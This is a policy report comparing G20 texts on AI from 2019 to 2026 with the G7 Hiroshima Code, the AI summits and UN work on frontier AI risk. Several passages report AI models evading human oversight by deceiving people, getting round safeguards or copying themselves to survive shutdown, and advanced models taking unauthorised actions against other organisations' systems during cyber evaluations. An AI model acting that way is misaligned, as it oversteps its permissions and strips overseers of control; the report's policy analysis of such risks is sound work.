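# The G20 and frontier AI risk, compared with the G7, the AI summits and the United Nations

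## The G20, the other forums and the AI principles of 2019

The Group of Twenty (G20) is an informal forum in which the governments of the world's largest economies coordinate economic policy. Its members are 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. Companies in two member countries, the United States and China, build most frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Models lose this status quickly. GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but had stopped being one well before 2026.

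The G20 has had principles on AI since 2019, but its texts contain almost nothing about catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of harm on a very large scale. Such harm could come from loss of human control over AI or from AI-aided cyber or biological attacks. For example, a model could guide someone with little laboratory training through making a pathogen that can start a pandemic. Governments have discussed these dangers in the G7, a smaller group of advanced democracies that began the Hiroshima AI Process on advanced AI in 2023; at the AI summits, which began the same year at Bletchley Park in England; and at the United Nations.

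The G20's membership makes it seem a reasonable forum for frontier AI risk. It includes China, which the G7 does not, and its members account for 85 percent of global economic output and about two-thirds of the world's population, according to *What Does the G20 Do?*, a guide from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. But the non-binding technology principles that G20 ministers agreed on in September 2026, the Carolina Principles, endorsed policies for faster innovation, investment and growth, according to *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) from the Indian news agency IANS. G20 leaders are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, according to Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026).

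### How the G20 works

The G20 began in 1999 as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors, in response to the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998. According to the G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto, France, backed by Italy, opposed the new body for fear that it would undermine the International Monetary Fund, while the United States and Japan strongly favoured it. Heads of state and government joined in 2008 in response to the global financial crisis. According to CFR, members agreed in 2008 and 2009 to spend $4 trillion to revive their economies. They also created the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system.

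Nothing since has matched that record. The Stimson Center, a US think tank, judges in *G20 2026* (2025) that the G20 has had most success in crises and when it keeps to economic and financial questions. It lists the Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, among the G20's successes. The leaders welcomed the fund in the *G-20 Bali Leaders' Declaration* (2022), citing an estimated shortfall of about $10 billion a year in funding for pandemic preparedness. So members have treated a threat to lives across the world as G20 business, at least when the problem was a lack of money.

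The G20 has no permanent secretariat to keep a subject on the agenda from one year to the next. One member holds the presidency for a year, hosts the summit and draws up the agenda in consultation with the others. According to the G20, its 19 member countries are divided into five groups, which take turns holding the presidency. The European Union and the African Union, which became a member in 2023, belong to none of the groups and so never preside. The previous and next hosts assist the current one, an arrangement known as the troika.

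A determined G20 presidency can change a great deal. South Africa's presidency in 2025 had 13 working groups on social and economic subjects, in addition to those on finance. The Global Summitry Project's *G20 Miami 2026, Pre-Summit Discussion* (2026) reports that the United States appears to have merged the whole structure into four groups. The United States also refused to accredit South Africa's delegation to a finance meeting in April 2026, although South Africa is a full member.

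The G20's work runs on two tracks. Finance ministers and central bank governors lead the finance track, which covers areas such as financial regulation, debt and taxation. Sherpas, the leaders' personal representatives, lead the sherpa track and, according to the G20, oversee the negotiations through the year. The sherpa track covers nearly everything else, from agriculture to tourism. AI has mostly been handled there too, by the Digital Economy Working Group. The finance officials, who have the G20's best record of handling dangers that spread across borders, have had little involvement in its AI texts.

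A passage on AI usually starts in the working group, goes to the digital ministers and ends up as a sentence or a paragraph in the leaders' declaration, the non-binding text that heads of state and government adopt at the summit. At each stage members decide by consensus, without a vote, so a text normally passes only if no member blocks it. The host can steer what members discuss, as Chatham House's *How the US could leverage its G20 presidency* (2025) says of Washington, but it cannot adopt a text alone.

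At their meeting in Bali in September 2022, for example, the digital ministers agreed on every substantive item about connectivity, skills and data, but issued no ministerial declaration because they did not agree on what to write about Russia's war against Ukraine. The Indonesian chair issued a G20 chair's summary (2022) instead. Even an adopted text has no force in international law, and each government decides for itself what to do about it.

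The G20's procedure is easier to judge beside those of the other three forums.

| Forum | Who sits there | Who drafts | How governments agree a text | Whether companies take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G20 | 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union | The year's presidency, in negotiation with the other members | Consensus | No seat; they send recommendations through an advisory group, Business20 |
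| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union | The year's presidency, in negotiation with the other members | Consensus | No seat; AI developers can pledge to follow the G7's code of conduct |
| AI summits | Governments that the host invites; the list changes each time | The host government | Each government chooses whether to sign | Yes; companies attend, and some have made safety pledges of their own |
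| United Nations (General Assembly) | 193 member states | The states that sponsor a resolution | Consensus if possible, otherwise a vote | No vote; they give advice in consultations and on expert panels |

The column on agreement matters most when one government objects. The host of an AI summit can publish a statement without the governments that refuse to sign it. In the General Assembly, a majority can outvote the objectors, as it did in March 2022, when the Assembly passed a resolution deploring Russia's aggression against Ukraine by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions. Eight months later, the G20 leaders needed Russia's agreement to their Bali declaration. They wrote that "most members" condemned the war, noted that there were other views, and added that the G20 "is not the forum to resolve security issues". The G7 also needs consensus, but among far fewer governments, which do not include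 Russia or China.

### The G20 AI Principles

G20 leaders first mentioned AI in a declaration at Buenos Aires in 2018, where they pledged to continue work on AI and other new technologies to promote growth and productivity (quoted in Dawe, Dobson and Ignatov 2022, in *2021 G20 Rome Summit Final Compliance Report*). The G20 adopted its AI principles a year later, under Japan's presidency.

The G20 took its AI principles from the OECD, a policy organisation of mostly rich democracies, whose members adopted them in a recommendation on 22 May 2019 after consulting a group of more than 50 experts. CR International's *OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence adopted & inspirational for G20* lists the governments that signed: the OECD's then 36 members and six others, including Argentina and Brazil. Eighteen days later, the G20's trade and digital ministers met in Tsukuba and annexed the principles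 to their statement almost word for word. At Osaka later in June, the G20 leaders welcomed the principles and committed to a "human-centered approach to AI".

The G20 brought in governments that had not signed the OECD's recommendation. Through it, China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa accepted a text under which those who build and run AI should respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values". But the terms were easy to accept, because the ministers described the principles as non-binding, every duty in them is a "should", and four of the five principles contain the qualifier "consistent with the state of art".

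The G20 AI Principles (2019) have two sections. Section 1 contains five principles for "AI actors", the organisations and people with an active part in an AI system's life, from design to operation. They cover inclusive growth and well-being; human-centred values and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. Section 2 has five recommendations to governments, on research investment, digital infrastructure, regulation, skills and international cooperation. The G20 "supports" the first section but only "takes note of" the second, which in diplomatic drafting means that it acknowledges the recommendations without agreeing to them.

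Safety comes under principle 1.4, which has three paragraphs:

- AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their life, so that they work properly and pose no "unreasonable safety risk". This applies in normal use, in foreseeable use or misuse, and in other adverse conditions.
- AI actors should keep systems traceable. They need records of the data, processes and decisions behind a system, so that someone can later analyse what it did and answer questions about it.
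- AI actors should manage risk systematically and continuously at each phase of a system's life. The risks listed are privacy, digital security, safety and bias.

Read generously, the principle already covers the pathogen case. A developer can foresee that someone will try to misuse a capable model in that way, and a model that helped would pose an unreasonable risk. But the principle does not define when a risk becomes unreasonable, and nobody has the job of deciding. It does not require a developer to test for dangerous abilities before release, or to hold a model back if tests find them. It also does not rank harms by size, so the same few lines cover a recruitment tool that disadvantages women and a model that could help to cause a pandemic. The principles hardly address loss of human control. The nearest phrase is "capacity for human determination", in principle 1.2, where it is an example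 of a safeguard for rights and democratic values.

The breadth was deliberate. The OECD's definition of an AI system, which Dawe and colleagues reproduce, covers any machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" in pursuit of objectives that people have set, including spam filters and programs that score loan applications. Governments were dealing with systems of that sort in 2019, when general-purpose models were still research projects that few people outside the field had used, and "frontier AI" was not yet a policy term. The challenges that ministers listed in the Tsukuba G20 statement (2019) reflect this: changes in the labour market, privacy, security, ethical issues, new digital divides and the need for skills. AGORA's *G20 Ministerial Statement on Trade and Digital Economy (Annex "G20 AI Principles")*, an entry in a database of AI governance documents,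 likewise tags the annex with two harms, discrimination and violations of civil or human rights.

The 2019 principles understandably leave out frontier models, which barely existed at the time. Because the text is general, it also doesn't need rewriting each time the technology changes. Digital Policy Alert's *G20 Leaders adopted Declaration in South Africa Summit* records that the G20's leaders were still reaffirming the principles in November 2025. It is harder to explain why the leaders added nothing more specific once frontier models had arrived.

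The summits of 2020 to 2022 added almost nothing on safety. In July 2020 G20 digital ministers did extend their support to Section 2, and each committed to advance the principles "in accordance with national priorities". They attached a list of the kinds of policy members were pursuing, which has just two entries under robustness, security and safety: guidelines, and research into practical tools. The G20's *Leaders' Declaration* (2020), from Riyadh, has a single sentence on AI, in which the leaders promise more discussion and take note of that list. In 2021 the emphasis moved to small companies. The G20 digital ministers in Trieste attached examples of how to help small firms and start-ups adopt AI, and the leaders in Rome promised to advance the principles with those firms' needs in mind.

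Dawe and colleagues graded members on the Rome promise and found average compliance of 73 percent. Ten members complied fully, nine complied in part, and South Africa did not comply. The grades covered the five recommendations of Section 2 and help for small firms, but not principle 1.4.

In 2022 the leaders' declaration no longer mentioned AI, even in its three paragraphs on digital technology. The digital ministers' summary from that September mentions it only in a list of technologies for which employers want skilled workers. The leaders adopted their declaration in Bali on 16 November, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

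## 2023 and 2024: other forums name catastrophic risk and the G20 does not

AI returned to the G20 leaders' declaration in September 2023, when India hosted the summit in New Delhi, nine months after ChatGPT's release. Over the following year the G7, the AI summits and the United Nations also adopted texts on AI. Many governments agreed to several of these texts, so readers can compare what the same governments accepted in different forums, sometimes only weeks apart.

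### New Delhi, September 2023

The *G20 New Delhi Leaders' Declaration* (2023) has one paragraph devoted to AI, with three commitments. The leaders list issues that responsible AI has to address, including human rights, fairness, safety, human oversight, bias and privacy. They reaffirm the 2019 principles, promise to promote AI for the UN's development goals, and promise to follow a "pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach" that takes account of AI's risks, which they do not specify.

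The main new promise was to "promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI". The leaders did not decide where these discussions would take place, who would lead them or when they should produce a result. They were much more specific about crypto-assets in the same part of the declaration, where they endorsed the Financial Stability Board's recommendations for regulation, asked the board to promote consistent rules across countries, and welcomed a shared workplan. The G20 could therefore assign work on a fast-moving technology to a named institution, but it did not do so for AI.

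The G20 Research Group later checked whether members had kept their promise of cooperation and discussions. Its *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) covered members' actions from 11 September 2023 to 10 October 2024. A member scored +1 if it had acted both to promote international cooperation on AI and to further discussions on its governance, 0 if it had done only the first, and −1 if it had done neither. All 20 members it graded scored +1, for an average compliance score of 100 percent.

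The perfect score mostly shows how little the promise required, since even a verbal reaffirmation could count as action. The evidence for Argentina included a seminar on web accessibility and AI, a regional conference, a UN resolution that the General Assembly adopted by consensus, and Argentina's decision to join a group of countries that support the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. Much of this activity took place outside the G20. Raina and Batra also took their list of AI risks from the 2019 principles, so a member could earn full marks without discussing catastrophic risk.

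### The G7's Code of Conduct, October 2023

On 30 October, seven weeks after the New Delhi summit, the G7 leaders issued a statement welcoming two texts from the Hiroshima AI Process (GovInfo, 2023). Both texts are for organisations that develop "the most advanced AI systems", and they share the same 11 headings. The *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* is the shorter and more general text. Under its first principle, developers should look for risks and reduce them, using both their own testers and independent ones, but it does not list particular dangers.

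The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* supplies the list. Under action 1, developers should test systems in secure environments at several points in their life, and in particular before release. One method is red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out what harm they can get it to do. Among other things, the tests should look at whether:

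- a model makes it easier to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, including for people who do not work for any state;
- it can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, although defenders may want the same ability;
- it can control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure;
- it can copy itself or train other models;
- a single event could start a chain reaction that harms "up to an entire city" or a whole field of activity.

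Under the G20's 2019 principles, a developer should make sure that a model poses no unreasonable safety risk in foreseeable misuse. The Code adds that the developer should test before release whether the model helps people make biological weapons. The item on self-copying concerns loss of control, because a model that could copy itself to other computers might keep running after its developer tried to shut it down.

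Several other actions support the tests. After release, developers should watch for misuse and can reward outsiders who report weaknesses (action 2). They should publish a report on each significant new model, including red-teaming results (action 3), and share information about dangerous capabilities with governments and other developers (action 4). They should also have risk management policies (action 5) and prioritize safety research (action 8).

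Under Action 6, developers should protect a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, from outside thieves and disloyal staff. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without its developer's safeguards. The remaining actions, which cover labels for AI-generated content, uses of AI for global problems, technical standards, and data protection, have little bearing on catastrophic risk.

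The Code is voluntary and leaves nearly all the work to developers, which may be companies, universities or public bodies. Governments promised to propose ways of monitoring whether developers follow it, which led to a reporting scheme in 2025. The Code shares a weakness with the 2019 principles. It says developers should not build or release systems in ways that pose "substantial risks" to safety, but the G7 did not define "substantial", so each developer has to decide when a test result is bad enough to stop.

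Both G7 texts build explicitly on the OECD's AI principles, which were also the source of the G20's, and add guidance for the most advanced systems. The G7 later extended its 11 guiding principles beyond developers in the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*. The G20 could also have added to its principles, but in New Delhi it only reaffirmed them.

### Bletchley, November 2023

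The first AI summit opened at Bletchley Park two days after the G7 statement. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists almost the same issues as the G20's New Delhi paragraph, in the same order. It also endorses a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation in nearly the same words, adding "proportionate". The drafters evidently worked from the G20 text.

They then added a paragraph on frontier AI that has no equivalent in the New Delhi declaration, warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. Deliberate harm would come from misuse, while unintentional harm could come from "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system does something its developers did not intend and cannot reliably correct. The governments were especially concerned about cybersecurity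 and biotechnology. They said the risks arise partly because nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes their abilities hard to predict. They called a better understanding of the risks especially urgent because AI was changing quickly and investment in it was accelerating.

China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey agreed to this text alongside the G7 countries. Most G20 members thus accepted a warning about catastrophic harm less than eight weeks after adopting a G20 declaration without one. A general refusal by the G20's large emerging economies to sign such language therefore cannot explain the omission.

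But the governments committed to little when they accepted the warning. They agreed to study the risks together and to develop "respective" policies, which could differ by country. They said developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities. The governments did not agree on a level of risk at which a developer should stop.

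In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh considers Bletchley unique in another way, because governments there took seriously, at least by implication, the possibility that the leading companies would succeed in building artificial general intelligence. The term roughly means AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work.

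A smaller group reached the more practical agreement on the second day. According to the UK chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (2023), the G7 countries, Australia, South Korea, Singapore and the European Union backed testing frontier models before and after release. Governments, as well as developers, would have a growing role in ensuring that outside evaluations took place. Leading AI companies took part, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. China, India and Brazil were not in this group. The UK also launched its AI Safety Institute, a public body with staff to test models, so it could start this work without waiting for other governments.

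### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and the UK co-hosted the next summit, which produced three government texts. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, reproduces all three. Ten countries and the European Union agreed to both the leaders' declaration and its annex on safety science, promising to support AI safety institutes and build links between them. The third text, the Seoul Ministerial Statement, had the support of the European Union and 27 countries, including India, Indonesia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

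The ministers used the term "severe risks" where the Bletchley text had "catastrophic", but they described the dangers in more detail. A frontier model could pose a severe risk if it gave non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons. It could also do so if it had the "capability or propensity" to "evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people, getting around safeguards, or copying itself without permission. An evaluation would have to measure both capability and propensity, because a model might be able to deceive its developers but rarely do it.

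The ministers also planned to identify thresholds, meaning levels at which a model's risk would be severe unless someone reduced it. In the pathogen case, a threshold might be the point at which a model gives an untrained person substantial help that they could not easily get elsewhere. Thresholds would clarify what earlier texts had left vague with the words "unreasonable" and "substantial". The governments did not set any at Seoul, but aimed to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris in early 2025.

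The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists 16 companies that accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Each agreed to publish a framework explaining how it measures severe risks and when it would consider them intolerable. If a company could not keep the risks below that threshold, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". No government at Bletchley or Seoul accepted a comparable duty.

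The weakness is that the promise is voluntary and the companies set the thresholds themselves, with advice from governments "as appropriate". Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the summits' scientific report on advanced AI, welcomed the commitments but said regulation would have to accompany them.

At the Seoul summit, China could not have joined the leaders' declaration because the hosts invited it only to the ministerial meeting, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the US think tank CSIS. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that Chinese officials attended that meeting in person and joined the discussions on safety. China could have signed the ministerial statement but did not, as The Independent reported. One Chinese company, Zhipu.ai, accepted the company commitments.

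China endorsed the general warning at Bletchley, but not the more detailed statement six months later. The other countries could still publish that statement because the summits do not require consensus. Brazil, which held the G20 presidency in 2024, is also missing from the ministers' list, although it had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration.

### The United Nations in 2024

Between the two summits, on 21 March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265 on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. It did so by consensus, so no G20 government blocked it. According to Raina and Batra, the Assembly called for cooperation to understand AI's risks and benefits, encouraged governments to prevent and reduce the risks, and asked for help for developing countries, including funding and training. It also recommended tools that let users recognise AI-generated content.

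The resolution covers frontier risk only because frontier models are AI systems. A government could cite it to support testing whether models can help someone make biological weapons, or to support spending the same money on digital skills. The leaders at Seoul nevertheless welcomed the resolution, which in their view had strengthened the worldwide understanding that AI systems need safeguards.

UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024, as part of a wider agreement on international cooperation. According to the news site IEU Monitoring (2024), the Compact and a report by the UN's advisory body on AI both supported better global monitoring of AI risks, a larger role for developing countries in governance, and a scientific panel on AI. The panel is the most relevant to catastrophic risk, because a standing group of scientists can assess dangers that the Compact does not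 mention. But a panel can only inform governments, and neither the resolution nor the Compact limits what a developer may build or release.

### Brazil's G20 presidency, 2024

When G20 digital ministers met in Maceió on 13 September 2024, they had all of this to draw on except the Compact and the advisory body's report, which came out later that month. The *G20 Ministerial Declaration* (2024) has a long passage on AI titled "Artificial intelligence for inclusive sustainable development and inequality reduction". In line with that title, the ministers wanted developing countries to have better access to computing power, data, skills and open-source technology. They welcomed a document on the resources countries need to use AI, and Brazil presented a toolkit for judging how ready a country is to use it.

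The ministers did worry that AI could widen gaps between and within countries and that it was speeding up the spread of disinformation and hate speech. They wanted AI systems that select or generate online content to be open to audit and under human oversight. For many governments, these problems were more pressing than the behaviour of models that a few companies build elsewhere. The ministers noted that a third of the world's people still had no internet connection.

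The G20 ministers wrote nothing about weapons, cyber attacks by AI or systems that escape control. They acknowledged two General Assembly resolutions on AI by name, but did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process or the Bletchley and Seoul summits, though the Seoul leaders had listed the G20 among the forums they wanted to work with. In New Delhi, G20 leaders had promised further discussions on "international governance for AI". The ministers narrowed the topic to "AI for inclusive sustainable development and inequality reduction".

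A search for four terms gives a rough check on the comparison. The search used the UK government's published copy of the Maceió text. Where a text lacks the exact term, the table gives the nearest phrase, if any.

| Text | "Frontier" | "Catastrophic" | "Loss of control" | "Safety" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G20 leaders, New Delhi, September 2023 | No | No | No | Twice in the AI paragraph, in general terms |
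| G7 Code of Conduct, October 2023 | No, but "advanced AI systems" | No, but harm to "an entire city" | No, but "self-replicating" models | Throughout |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | No, but "issues of control" | Throughout |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Yes | No, but "severe risks" | No, but "evade human oversight" | Throughout |
| G20 digital ministers, Maceió, September 2024 | No | No | No | Twice, on the digital economy and online safety education |

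Searching only for exact words would be misleading, because the G7's Code lacks three of the four terms yet has the most detailed list of dangers of any text here. Unlike the Code, the G20 texts have no substitutes for the missing terms. The closest is "human oversight", which appears in both G20 texts. In New Delhi it is one item in a long list, and in Maceió it applies to AI that moderates, personalises or generates online content.

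When G20 leaders met in Rio de Janeiro in November 2024, they returned to the New Delhi wording on international governance and added that the discussions should include the voices of developing countries. *The role of social participation in the inclusion of Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchet, 2024), an article for the Brazilian presidency's website, presents AI in the Rio declaration as a question of sustainable development and human rights. It highlights the principles of transparency, explainability, non-discrimination, privacy and data protection, all of which G20 members had already accepted in 2019.

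## 2025 and 2026: the G20 turns to development, then to light regulation

South Africa chaired the G20 in 2025 and kept Brazil's emphasis on development. The United States took over for 2026 and replaced that agenda with growth and lighter regulation. Neither presidency had produced a G20 text on catastrophic risk by early December 2026, although the financial watchdog the G20 created was warning ministers about frontier AI by then.

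### Johannesburg, November 2025

The G20's Johannesburg declaration (2025) has four paragraphs on AI, three of them about development. The leaders welcomed the work of a South African task force on AI and noted a new UNESCO facility that helps governments shape AI policy. They also welcomed the AI for Africa Initiative, a voluntary platform for cooperation between the G20 and the African Union. The initiative is meant to help African countries get computing power, training, data and infrastructure, and to develop "Africa-centric sovereign AI capabilities".

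In the remaining paragraph, on risk, the leaders reaffirmed the 2019 principles. To achieve "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", they listed most of the same issues to address as at New Delhi, including safety and "appropriate human oversight". But they dropped the New Delhi phrase "international governance for AI" and promised only discussions to unlock AI's potential, share its benefits and mitigate its risks. They recognised a role for the United Nations and other existing forums in promoting cooperation on AI.

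The leaders could also have discussed catastrophic risk elsewhere in the declaration. It has six paragraphs on disasters, which the leaders said can be "human-made", but their examples were earthquakes, extreme heat, floods, droughts and wildfires. They also covered pandemic preparedness at length without connecting it to AI. The word "catastrophe" appears only in passages on bonds and insurance. These priorities made sense for the host. The leaders noted that over 600 million Africans have no electricity, and a government facing that shortage may well care more about access to AI than about the behaviour of models it cannot yet run.

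The United States boycotted the summit, and Sidiropoulos (2025) writes in *The U.S. G20 Presidency* that this overshadowed South Africa's agenda. Argentina attended but said it could not endorse the declaration because of its treatment of geopolitical issues, not its passage on AI. The Johannesburg text therefore had weaker backing than earlier declarations and lacked the support of the country where most leading AI companies are based. The South African think tank IEJ, in its *Leaders' Declaration Analysis Report* (2026), stresses the trade-off between ambition and agreement in groups that decide by consensus.

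The leaders ended by asking that all members take part "on an equal footing" in G20 events, including summits. Within days, President Trump said South Africa would not be invited to Miami. His administration has since kept the country out of the 2026 meetings.

### The other forums

The AI summits also moved away from catastrophic risk. At the Paris summit in February 2025, governments did not agree on any of the risk thresholds planned at Seoul. The Paris statement put more weight on access, sustainability and public benefit. China and India signed it, while the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The UK thought the statement did too little on national security and lacked practical clarity on global governance. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, recalls that Vice President JD Vance used the summit to warn against paralysing AI with regulation.

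India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. The United States and China both endorsed its non-binding declaration, which focused on spreading the benefits of AI.

The G7 did more on AI than the G20, though not necessarily on its dangers. According to Scott in *G7 France*, G7 leaders made a record 70 commitments on digital technology at Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025, and just over 67 percent of them concerned AI. This count doesn't show how many dealt with severe risks, and the leaders' main AI statement was about prosperity.

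Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the G7 updated the reporting scheme for its Code of Conduct in May 2026, but that the leaders' texts from Évian, France, a month later did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process. The leaders had lunch with executives from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The leaders' AI commitments were mostly about protecting children, for example from AI-generated sexual abuse material.

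The United Nations moved in the opposite direction. Its new 40-member scientific panel, led by Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report in July 2026. According to a summary by Tanner and colleagues, the report says that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. The panel warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. It made no policy recommendations because its leaders feared that these would politicise the science.

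The panel presented the report in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was open to all UN member states. "Safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" was one of four themes. The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help for countries to develop and use AI) first, while most other groups ranked safety first. So the preference for development in the G20's texts from Brazil and South Africa is common among governments well beyond the G20. The United States sent an official from the White House science office, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

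### Chapel Hill, September 2026

According to the Global Summitry Project, the US presidency has taken a narrowly economic view of the G20's purpose, and the first of its three themes is removing regulatory burdens. Ministers discussed AI mainly at a meeting on innovation in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September. Stan reports that before the meeting, a White House official said Washington would press other members not to create new bodies to oversee AI.

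The same administration was treating some frontier models as a security matter at home. An executive order in June set up a classified process for identifying "covered frontier models" and a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access up to 30 days before release. The Chapel Hill texts include none of this.

The ministers issued two of them. The G20's *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* contain 24 points on research, commercialisation and adoption, each something the ministers "aim to" do. None mentions AI by name. Many are about money or speed, such as simpler grant applications and public purchasing that creates early markets for new products. A few would affect a government that wanted developers to test frontier models for dangerous abilities before release.

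| Clause | What the ministers support | Effect on a rule requiring tests before release |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble | Members make their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty", while allowing for international discussions | A country can adopt the rule, but gets no help in making it international |
| II.5 | Faster approval of pilot projects, since supervised environments "carry lower risk" | Could mean lighter checks on the tests themselves |
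| III.1 | Applying existing rules for each sector, where appropriate | Offers little, because a general-purpose model belongs to no single sector |
| III.2 | Focusing new rules on "novel considerations" that existing law cannot adequately address | Allows the rule if the government can show a gap |
| III.4 | Standards based on performance and outcomes | Allows a limit on risk that developers can meet in different ways |
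| III.6 | Considering the cost of "delayed or forgone adoption", among other factors | Counts against the rule, because testing takes time |

The sector approach works well for many uses of AI. A bank regulator, for example, already knows what can go wrong with a program that scores loan applications. But no existing regulator is an obvious choice to check whether a general-purpose model could help someone make a pathogen. A government could reasonably call that risk a "novel consideration" and regulate it, so the Principles do not rule out laws on frontier AI.

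The ministers do lean against such laws, because they want governments to consider the harm of adopting a technology too late and have no matching clause on the harm of releasing it too early. They also assume that supervised testing is fairly safe, which is doubtful for frontier models. During cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, advanced models took unauthorised actions against other organisations' systems, according to The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern' to global financial system*.

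The ministers did discuss AI by name in the longer G20 Innovation Ministerial Statement (2026). It covers trials of AI in public services, workers' skills, intellectual property, technical standards and supply chains. The ministers repeat the passage on national sovereignty and support "sector-specific, risk-based approaches" where appropriate. They "acknowledge" the 2019 AI principles, a weaker verb than the "reaffirm" used in Johannesburg.

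Neither text contains the words "frontier", "catastrophic" or "severe", or any reference to weapons, cyber attacks or loss of control. "Safety" appears once, in a passage on using AI to compare product test data between trading partners. The ministers wrote of "protecting our peoples from risks" but did not name the risks. They also left out "human oversight", which was in the New Delhi, Maceió and Johannesburg texts, and instead affirmed that consumers "will determine which AI models best meet their needs". Competition can show which models are useful, but it is a weak safeguard against an AI-aided pandemic, because most of the victims would not be the developer's customers.

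Some press coverage made the agreement sound stricter than it is. A Bloomberg report, which The Star published as *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members*, described the Principles as telling countries to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI. The US wanted such a commitment before the meeting, but neither text contains one. The US secured only a preference for existing rules, and a new AI regulator would be compatible with clause III.2 if it did a job that existing agencies could not.

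Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that all G20 nations had endorsed the framework. But the ministers wrote only on behalf of those "who assembled in Chapel Hill", so his "all" probably leaves out South Africa. China's vice commerce minister, Jiang Chenghua, took part and held separate meetings with the heads of the US, Brazilian, Italian and Russian delegations, according to the Chinese business outlet 第一财经 (Yicai), in *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). Japan's trade minister, the European Commission's Henna Virkkunen, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia also attended, and Elon Musk joined by video.

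Jiang called for a global system of AI governance with broad support and for the United Nations to be the main channel for setting AI standards. The ministers' texts included neither idea, but China still accepted them. Canada had signalled before the meeting that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety. The Principles mention building public trust as a way to support adoption, but do not mention safety.

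Huang told reporters that governments should regulate "practical and actual harm" and not "theoretical and hypothetical harm". By that standard, governments could not act on the risk of an AI-aided pandemic until one had happened. Virkkunen cited recent attacks by AI models acting without authorisation and said governments should prepare for such risks together. She added that agreement among so many countries was not easy.

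### The warning to finance ministers

The most direct warning about frontier AI in the G20 came through the finance track. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors before they met in Asheville, also in North Carolina, on 31 August and 1 September 2026. He warned that frontier AI could change the "speed, scale and economics" of cyber risk and undermine confidence across the whole financial system, according to the summary of *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026).

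Part of the danger is that many banks rely on the same few technology companies, so an attacker who uses a model to find a flaw in one supplier's systems could disrupt many banks at once. The Record describes a worst case from Britain's official risk register, in which attackers overwrite financial data and recovery takes years. Customers who no longer trusted their account balances might then rush to withdraw their money. Bailey wanted firms to be able to restore systems from "bare metal", meaning on machines with no working software left.

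Bailey also asked governments to support "safe and responsible model release and deployment" as a priority, according to a Financial Stability Board press release (2026). This request covers the models developers release as well as how banks defend themselves, so it is close to what ministers discussed at Seoul. He warned that many countries lack safeguards on the development and release of advanced models, and that the risks "will not respect national borders" (quoted in Roland, 2026, *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*). His argument points towards international action, but two days later the ministers in Chapel Hill stressed national sovereignty.

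The finance ministers took up little of it. In the G20 Chair's Statement from Asheville (2026), they welcomed investment in AI and recognised the importance of addressing risks, "including potential financial sector and other sector-specific risks". They mentioned AI and cyber security together only to recommend using AI "to strengthen cyber resilience". They also looked forward to a Financial Stability Board paper on how to adopt AI responsibly, and raised fraudsters' use of AI. They did not mention frontier models or safeguards on releasing them.

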